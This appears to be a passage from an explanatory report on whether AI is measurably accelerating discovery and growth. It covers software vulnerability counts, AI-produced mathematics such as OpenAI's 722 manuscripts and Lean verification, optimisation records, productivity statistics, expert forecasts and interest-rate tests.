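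A higher benchmark score also doesn't translate directly into more useful work. METR reports in another note that when recent AI agents' solutions passed an automated programming test, the people who maintain the software would still have rejected about half of them, because the code fell short in ways the test didn't check. Higher-scoring models may eventually fix this too, but the score alone doesn't show whether they have.

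Even a real doubling in the speed of AI research would mainly change how soon AI can do other kinds of research. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, AI goes from a hundredth of human research effort to matching it in about 17 months. If every trend behind that growth ran twice as fast, it would take about eight and a half months. After that, diminishing returns and slow steps such as clinical trials would still limit the speed of technological change. Public records of discoveries provide a separate test of whether research more broadly is speeding up, which Anthropic's index can't show because it would rise just as fast if the company's models only helped to invent better models.

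## Measurements of discovery and output outside AI research

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR plotted all the public records of discoveries they could find, to see whether any had begun to rise faster around January 2026, when AI might first have had a visible effect. They counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, such as a proved theorem or a faster computer program. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. Mathematics had probably sped up, though it is hard to measure by how much, and seven records of optimisation showed no clear change.

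This method doesn't require anyone to decide how much credit AI deserves for each discovery. A mathematician's discovery counts even if the idea came from a chatbot and the mathematician never mentioned it. But the method doesn't show what caused any speed-up, and it would miss any discoveries that companies keep secret. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and although Cunningham and Rush audited the results, they think mistakes probably remain.

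### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could exploit. The table covers the data-transfer tool cURL, the internet encryption software OpenSSL, the Firefox browser, and Microsoft's products. The fourth column compares the daily rate of disclosures in 2026 with the rate in 2025.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Change in rate | Share credited to AI |
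|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8-fold | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11-fold | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8-fold | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5-fold | 1.3% |

The US government's database of software vulnerabilities gained as many entries by early August 2026 as in all of 2025, which is about 1.7 times the 2025 rate.

AI probably caused much of the rise at cURL and OpenSSL, where most of the extra disclosures carry an AI credit. These credits are imprecise, though, and 14 of the 15 at cURL show only that the finder worked for an AI-security company. At Microsoft and Firefox, AI credits account for a small part of the rise. The rest may have come from finders who did not mention using AI, or from companies that searched harder by ordinary means because they feared AI-assisted attacks.

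The totals overstate the growth in important discoveries. Cunningham and Rush found that the more severe categories also grew, but generally more slowly. The security company VulnCheck reported 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. Exploitation can come months or years after disclosure, so that gap may narrow.

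Most of these flaws had also been in the software for some time before anyone found them. If AI is working through a backlog, the rate of discovery could fall again once the easier flaws are gone. The figures are good evidence that AI can speed up a search for existing flaws, but not that it can speed up invention.

### Counting solved problems in mathematics

Mathematicians usually post their papers on the website arXiv before peer review. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, they posted 377 papers in January 2026 and 743 in July, compared with an average of 368 a month in 2025. AI makes it easier to write papers as well as to prove theorems, so the number of papers can double without discoveries doubling.

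Lists of open problems are a better measure because someone has already decided the problems are worth solving. The mathematician Ben Green has kept a list of 100 since 2018. People solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. By mid-August 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had settled two more and half of a third, with AI involved in one of the two and in the half. At the old rate, the expected number by then was about 1.15, with about an 11% chance of three or more. If the half counts as a full solution, this is weak evidence of a speedup.

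Paul Erdős left a much longer list of problems, and solutions to them seem to have sped up in 2024 and again in 2026. But Cunningham and Rush estimated the solution dates from the years of the papers cited on Thomas Bloom's website about the problems, and Bloom warns against using his site this way. Cunningham and Rush also have no good explanation for the rise in 2024, when AI systems were much weaker.

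The label "open" can also be misleading. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Bloom's site listed a problem as "open" if he personally didn't know of a solution.

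Later results were real discoveries. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that nine mathematicians verified the argument. Bloom had put the conjecture on his list of the ten most important Erdős problems only weeks earlier, so the problem wasn't chosen to make AI look good.

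In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is on Stephen Smale's well-known 1998 list of 18 problems, but Liu notes that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The METR note came out before the largest release of AI mathematics so far. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, which covered roughly one problem in eleven. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

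OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, about half the results were released without full verification.

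About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Outsiders have run some of these checks. For instance, Aryal compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects to study their structure in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026).

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that this statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 theorems translated by hand and then reviewed, yet AI audits still found mistakes in the translations for 11 of the Annals papers. It also reports that a public collection of 3,604 formal statements has needed 511 corrections for mistakes of this kind.

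The problem has already arisen with OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, but a different one. Liu points out that that solution covers a version of the problem with an outside force, not the version that carries a million-dollar prize.

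There is less evidence that the results without Lean proofs are correct. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI proof-checker he works on, found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the 722 manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some may have serious errors.

Even if mathematicians accept only the 42% of results with Lean proofs, and a fifth of those turn out to have the wrong formal statement, about 125 of the 372 new results would remain. People had been solving fewer than two problems a year from Green's list. But Green chose his problems in advance, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knows how it chose its 4,000. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model generated some of the questions, rather than anyone at OpenAI. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures as well.

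How much of the work AI did alone is also uncertain. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

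The number of solved mathematical problems is almost certainly growing faster than before. Mathematicians' understanding may not be, because other researchers can build little on a proof that nobody can follow. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's formal proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% in Lean's main library of mostly human work. Mathematicians normally state such claims to make a proof clearer or to reuse them.

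Since then, the claims have outgrown mathematicians' ability to check them. In late October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven problems with a million-dollar prize, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Liu, Alpöge released it as a Lean formalisation, reportedly 17 million lines long, with only a short explanatory note. If the proof holds up, AI will have solved a problem that had been open for more than 160 years, but mathematicians may still need years to understand why the hypothesis is true.

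### Optimisation records

Optimisation means making an existing method faster or more efficient. The seven optimisation records that Cunningham and Rush collected show steady or slowing progress, with no change in 2026 like the one in vulnerabilities.

The chess program Stockfish is the best-measured case. A tester plays every development version 20,000 times against the same older version on the same machine, so only better software can improve the score. Stockfish has gained about 675 points on the Elo scale of chess strength since 2013, or around 50 a year, and the pace hasn't risen. Its main code includes exactly one change credited to a language model, and that change made the program 0.6% faster.

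AI has contributed more to two contests in training small AI models quickly. In one, an AI system cut the record for training an image classifier from 2.59 seconds to about two, which was not an unusually large step for that contest. In the other, where competitors train a small language model, AI is credited with five contributions, but they account for a fairly small share of the progress. Competitors have improved that record regularly since September 2025, and some may have used AI without mentioning it.

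The other four records are poor tests of what happened in 2026. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems such as delivery routes, gets one major release a year, and the data end with 2025. The record for compressing a large file of Wikipedia text hasn't been broken since October 2023. The best proven bound for matrix multiplication last improved in 2024, after decades of ever smaller improvements. The fourth record comes from a public library of planning problems, where improved solutions arrive in irregular waves and contributors don't consistently report AI use.

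Cunningham and Rush still find the result puzzling. In January 2026, researchers reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing power. If improvements are that easy to find, more of them should have appeared in the public records by August.

An impressive optimisation can make little difference overall if it speeds up only a small part of a process. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training as a whole by 1%.

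### Why AI has helped some searches more than others

Cunningham and Rush suggest four possible explanations for the differences. People may have spent much more on AI in some fields. Anthropic, for example, promised up to $100 million of free use of its Claude Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Language models may also be better suited to some problems, either inherently or because developers trained them for those problems. Companies may be hiding discoveries in some fields, which seems most likely for AI algorithms. Finally, poor data may mask a real acceleration.

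The chess program Stockfish has public code, and its progress is measured unusually well, so neither secrecy nor poor data can explain why that progress hasn't sped up. Low spending could explain it, since few companies have a reason to pay for a better chess program.

The cost of checking an answer is probably also important. Suppose each attempt costs *a*, each check costs *c*, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed. The average cost of a correct result is then

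(a + c)/p.

If an attempt costs $1, checking it by computer costs ten cents, and one attempt in a hundred works, a correct result costs $110. If an expert instead needs a day to check each attempt, at $500 a day, a correct result costs $50,100. Cheaper AI would barely reduce that, because nearly all the money is spent on checking.

Vulnerabilities and formal proofs are easy to check. A researcher can run an attack and see whether it works, and Lean can reject a faulty proof without a mathematician reading it. AI can therefore be useful in these areas even if most of its attempts fail. Bad attempts are a serious burden when people have to filter them out. In January 2026, cURL's maintainers stopped paying for reports of flaws after receiving many false, AI-written ones.

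AI seems to help most where checking a result takes little effort and people have left many separate targets unexamined. Much of the world's software has never had a careful security review, and many open problems in mathematics have had few serious attempts. Easy checking isn't enough on its own. A computer can also test a change to the chess engine Stockfish by playing games, but Stockfish's developers have been testing small changes this way since 2013, so they have probably found most of the easy ones.

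The available data make such fields look more common than they are. Cunningham and Rush note that single-number measures of progress mostly exist for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Physicists, chemists and biologists usually judge one another's work by its quality, which yearly totals don't measure. We therefore know least about progress in the sciences that are most important for new medicines and materials.

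### More papers and more code

In *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), economist James Brand looked for an acceleration across many sciences, using records of nearly all arXiv papers from about the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000. The number of papers in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but the other large categories showed at most a slight and recent speedup. Most of the June study's data come from before the jump in combinatorics papers, so the two findings don't conflict.

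Authors who had posted papers before 2020 are now named on more papers a year. But the rise disappears when each paper's credit is divided among its authors, because teams have grown. Papers in mathematical fields also don't contain more theorems than before.

To test whether researchers were using AI to catch mistakes, Brand also had GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs. He expected fewer errors in recent papers if their authors had already run similar checks. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than in earlier years, so many mathematicians apparently weren't using even this cheap check. AI reviewers make mistakes too, but the comparison is still informative if they make about as many on old papers as on new ones.

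In medicine, the same tools have made citations of nonexistent sources more common. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page includes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues. One paper in 2,828 cited such a source in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. The share is still small, but a rising number of papers can include worse ones.

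In software, too, AI has increased activity more than finished products. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liuyan Yang measured AI's effect at successive stages of software production. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Brand cites a larger effect on lines of code written, which grew more than tenfold.

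A programmer can quickly check whether code runs, but it takes much longer to decide whether a feature is worth having, fit it into a larger product and persuade people to use it. These slower steps act like the bottlenecks in growth models. Still, a 30% rise in releases is substantial, and some of the extra code may have gone into products that weren't ready when the study ended.

### Experiments in the laboratory

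The most careful test of AI in a physical laboratory was meant to find out whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic code.

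About 5% of participants with AI (four people) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 7% of those without it (five people). These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped or hurt. Participants with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, but with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

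The trial is a reason not to infer laboratory skill from test scores, since AI models already did very well on written biology questions. But the models it used are now well out of date, and professional biologists may benefit differently. The trial measured whether people could carry out known procedures, not whether they could discover anything.

MIT has disavowed a study that seemed to offer excellent evidence that AI speeds up discovery. In late 2024, an MIT doctoral student reported that an AI tool had helped more than 1,000 scientists at a large American company discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents, and leading economists praised the work. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn.

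The withdrawn figures are not evidence either way. The study circulated for six months, which mainly shows how long an attractive result can last when others can't inspect the data. By contrast, the proof checker Lean rejects a false proof immediately.

### Productivity statistics

In November 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming reported for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that US output per hour grew by about 2.2% a year between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and mid-2025, compared with 1.4% in 2015–2019. From workers' reports of time saved, they estimated that generative AI could have raised productivity by up to 1.3% in total, which would be about two-thirds of the extra growth.

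This is an upper estimate, because workers may not turn all the time they save into extra output. The starting date also raises measured growth, since productivity had fallen in 2022 and some of the later growth was a recovery. Productivity growth rose more in industries whose workers reported saving more time, as one would expect if AI were responsible. But those industries, such as software, may have sped up for other reasons.

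Quarterly figures are too erratic to settle whether AI has sped up productivity growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, but it was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier.

*Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and elsewhere, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or slightly less than half a percentage point a year. Small gains are hard for an executive to notice, so these answers don't rule out the St. Louis estimate.

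Even if AI caused all of the recent improvement, growth of 2.2% is below the 2.8% of the 1995–2004 surge and a tenth of the 22% needed to fit a century of growth into a decade. These statistics rule out a speedup of that size in the economy by mid-2025, but they are weak evidence about discovery in 2026, because discoveries can take years to raise measured output.

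## Surveys, forecasts and market prices

Because growth statistics lag behind, researchers also ask informed people what they expect. Their answers vary enormously, partly because the questions do.

### A threefold acceleration

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict, asked a small group whether AI progress would soon triple in speed. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes the answers of eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records on other subjects.

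They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, the same two quantities as in Cotra's calculation.

At the growth rates MacAskill and Moorhouse use, methods would have to improve about 5.7 times as fast as before to meet this threshold if computing power stayed on its old trend. Under Cotra's assumption about experiments, that would take roughly 33 times as much research labour.

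The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their forecast to 18%, while the experts stayed at about 20%. Supposing that AI succeeded at day-long research tasks changed either group's forecast little, since many of them already expected this by 2027.

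The two groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. They considered four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year. The median superforecaster gave each less than a 0.5% chance, and the median expert gave each more than 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

Part of that disagreement may come from how people read the question. In their written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this. With only eight experts, one or two different answers could also have changed the median a lot, and METR treats the results as only suggestive.

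### Different questions, different dates

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

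The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected the agreement in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Including the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century would move the date by which they thought it 50% likely to the late 2050s.

The panel also compared AI with past technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 its impact would be comparable to that of electricity, and another 35% chance that it would be comparable to or greater than that of agriculture, one of the changes behind Hanson's growth modes.

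Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It published its latest results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that only about 10% of those invited replied, and that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

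AI Impacts asked some people when AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the answers should be similar. Yet the first group gave an even chance of this happening by 2042, and the second by 2098. The researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

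| Who answered | When | What they were dating | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation open to automation | 2098 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists, if they ever do before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers | October 2026 | AI that matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 3–5 years away |

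The last row comes from a small online survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% of them thought that AGI already existed, while 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These answers could have come from different people, but they show that "AGI" means very different things even to people who work on AI.

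Survey forecasts also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each participant in the AI Impacts surveys gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts must fit a curve to each participant's answers and then combine the curves. For example, if three researchers see a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by 2030, 2040 and 2150 respectively, the median year is 2040 but the average is 2073.

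The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of an earlier question about rapid AI progress by 2030. It had presented 23% as the probability that experts gave to this scenario, but panellists had estimated what share of the panel would later say that the scenario had come true. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

### What economists expect

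In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about growth directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

The median person in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, according to the abstract of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Standard medium-run forecasts are for 2.0% growth. The extra half a percentage point would shorten the economy's doubling time from 35 years to 28, but fitting a century's growth into a decade would require 22% a year.

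Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. This fits Coey's view that economists and AI researchers disagree largely about weak links. Economists can therefore expect little growth without underestimating how fast AI will improve, and news of faster progress in AI research would change many of their forecasts less than one might expect.

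### New forecasts in late 2026

In September 2026, 22 researchers warned of an "intelligence explosion", Good's phrase from 1965. Their paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that fully automated AI research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

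A Chinese news report, 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, describes the calculation behind this. The paper measures returns to research effort with *r*, which corresponds to λ/β in the idea-production equation, so the feedback accelerates on its own when *r* is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

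The comparable figure for the US economy is only about 0.32. AI software may well be easier to improve than the whole economy. But in the past, human researchers working on AI also had more computing power to experiment with every year. Millions of automated researchers sharing the same chips would have far less each, so the old returns might not last. The paper describes an explosion as uncertain. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns among the things that, according to the paper, could slow or prevent it.

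Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts. Its February 2026 edition treats a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030. That range is consistent with the September paper, which calls an explosion possible rather than likely, but it is of little use for estimating a probability.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November led several forecasters to make much stronger predictions. The AI Futures Project, a small group, tries to predict when an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, the group member who expected the fastest progress had given it an even chance of happening before 2029.

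They read METR's figures as meaning that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, whereas in August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November. One of their new methods keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate, and gives a median date of February 2027. But the low probability may mean that something in the model is wrong, and keeping its most extreme simulations won't fix that. Simpler extrapolations in the same update give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All of these dates would be later if the true speedup were near the bottom of METR's range.

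Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about technology, also changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) expects AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly arrive in 2027.

Besides METR's findings, Patel cites how much AI OpenAI's researchers use. Over the summer, the tenth who use it most went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. This measures their usage, not what they get from it. His main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of well-defined problems by persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has objected that there is little evidence of AI producing powerful new questions.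 Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because companies want methods that work and care little about theory.

He is probably right about what companies want, but the analogy is weaker for checking. Testing a new training method costs far more than checking a formal proof, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who was undecided about a growth acceleration in 2020, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. METR's assessment prompted most of these changes of view, so they don't independently confirm one another.

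The best-known sceptics doubt that the current kind of AI can get that far. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part in the September paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. He has long argued that language models lack a working model of the physical world and so won't reach human-level intelligence. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that language models remain unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Neither objection rules out faster progress in mathematics and programming, but both matter more for laboratories and factories.

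Nearly everyone in this debate has an interest in the outcome. Pachocki's and Clark's employers attract investors by promising very powerful AI, although both men signed their paper in a personal capacity and it calls for government controls on companies like their employers. Safety researchers get more attention and funding if danger seems close. LeCun has founded a company that is developing an alternative to language models. People with such interests can still be right, but their interests are a reason to give more weight to forecasts that state a date and a probability, because others can score those later.

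### What interest rates imply

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices might be a better guide. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes using long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) to test whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. Borrowers must then offer savers more, so rates rise. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so rates should rise in that case too.

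In the standard textbook version,

r = ρ + γ·g,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person and γ describes how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 0.5% and γ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 2.5%, and growth of 30% gives 30.5%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would add about one percentage point.

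Real rates on 30-year US government bonds were about 1.5% in early 2023 and about 2.5% in 2025. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

The test can detect a confident expectation but easily misses a modest one. Suppose growth stays at 2% for ten years and then may jump to 30% for the following twenty. The table uses the equation above to calculate the real yield of a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end.

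| Chance of the jump | Yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 21.2% |

The yield rises slowly at first as the chance of explosive growth increases, because a dollar in thirty years is worth much more to people if growth stays slow, so that possibility mostly determines the bond's price. A 10% chance of explosive growth adds less than half a percentage point, which the effects of government deficits or central bank policy could easily hide. If AI had caused the whole rise in rates from 2023 to 2025, that rise would imply about a 26% chance of explosive growth in this example, but it has more ordinary explanations.

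Believers might also be unable to correct the price. To profit, they would have to bet against long-term bonds or borrow for decades at today's rates. A fund that does so may lose money for years before the evidence arrives, and its clients may withdraw their money before then. Ordinary people can't borrow much against income that they expect only because of AI. If AI causes a catastrophe, any profit from the bet would be worthless. Buying shares in AI companies is much easier, but high share prices may mean only that investors expect those companies to earn a lot, not that they expect the whole economy to grow faster.

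The theory may also be too simple. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Someone who expects AI to produce a drug that adds twenty healthy years of life might save more to afford it, which would hold interest rates down. Low rates in 2025 are therefore good evidence that investors as a whole did not confidently expect explosive growth within a decade or so, but only weak evidence that they put the chance below 10 or 20%. They cannot be used to tell how investors judged the events of late 2026.

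### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve on tests. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted how long a task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The best figure at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added results for an early version of Claude Mythos, which had already reached 3.1 hours.

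Optimists can also overestimate progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated from Anthropic's own index that Mythos should manage about six hours on the same measure, twice the actual result. He thought at the time that it was too early to say whether AI progress had accelerated.

AI researchers have brought their dates forward too. The year by which they gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the answers from late 2024. Most of the change came in the year after ChatGPT's release, so one product seems to have changed their opinions more than the previous six years of research. In the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers gave at least even odds that AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by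 2028. OpenAI's systems now routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, so AI very probably gained this ability ahead of that date.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds that every group of experts it reviewed had shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years, and that none seems especially reliable. Sceptics have no better a record. Gary Marcus, for example, published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

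Forecasts that technology would transform all of society have more often predicted change too early. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and Kurzweil expected a century's worth of progress between 2000 and 2014. Transforming society depends on many things, including cheap robots, willing customers and new laws, while test scores can rise with a better model alone.

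Someone in 2023 could therefore have been far too cautious about AI's progress on mathematics problems and still too optimistic about how soon it would change hospitals or building sites. The recent surprises are a good reason to expect AI to pass further tests sooner than most surveys suggest, but they justify a smaller change in forecasts of economic growth.
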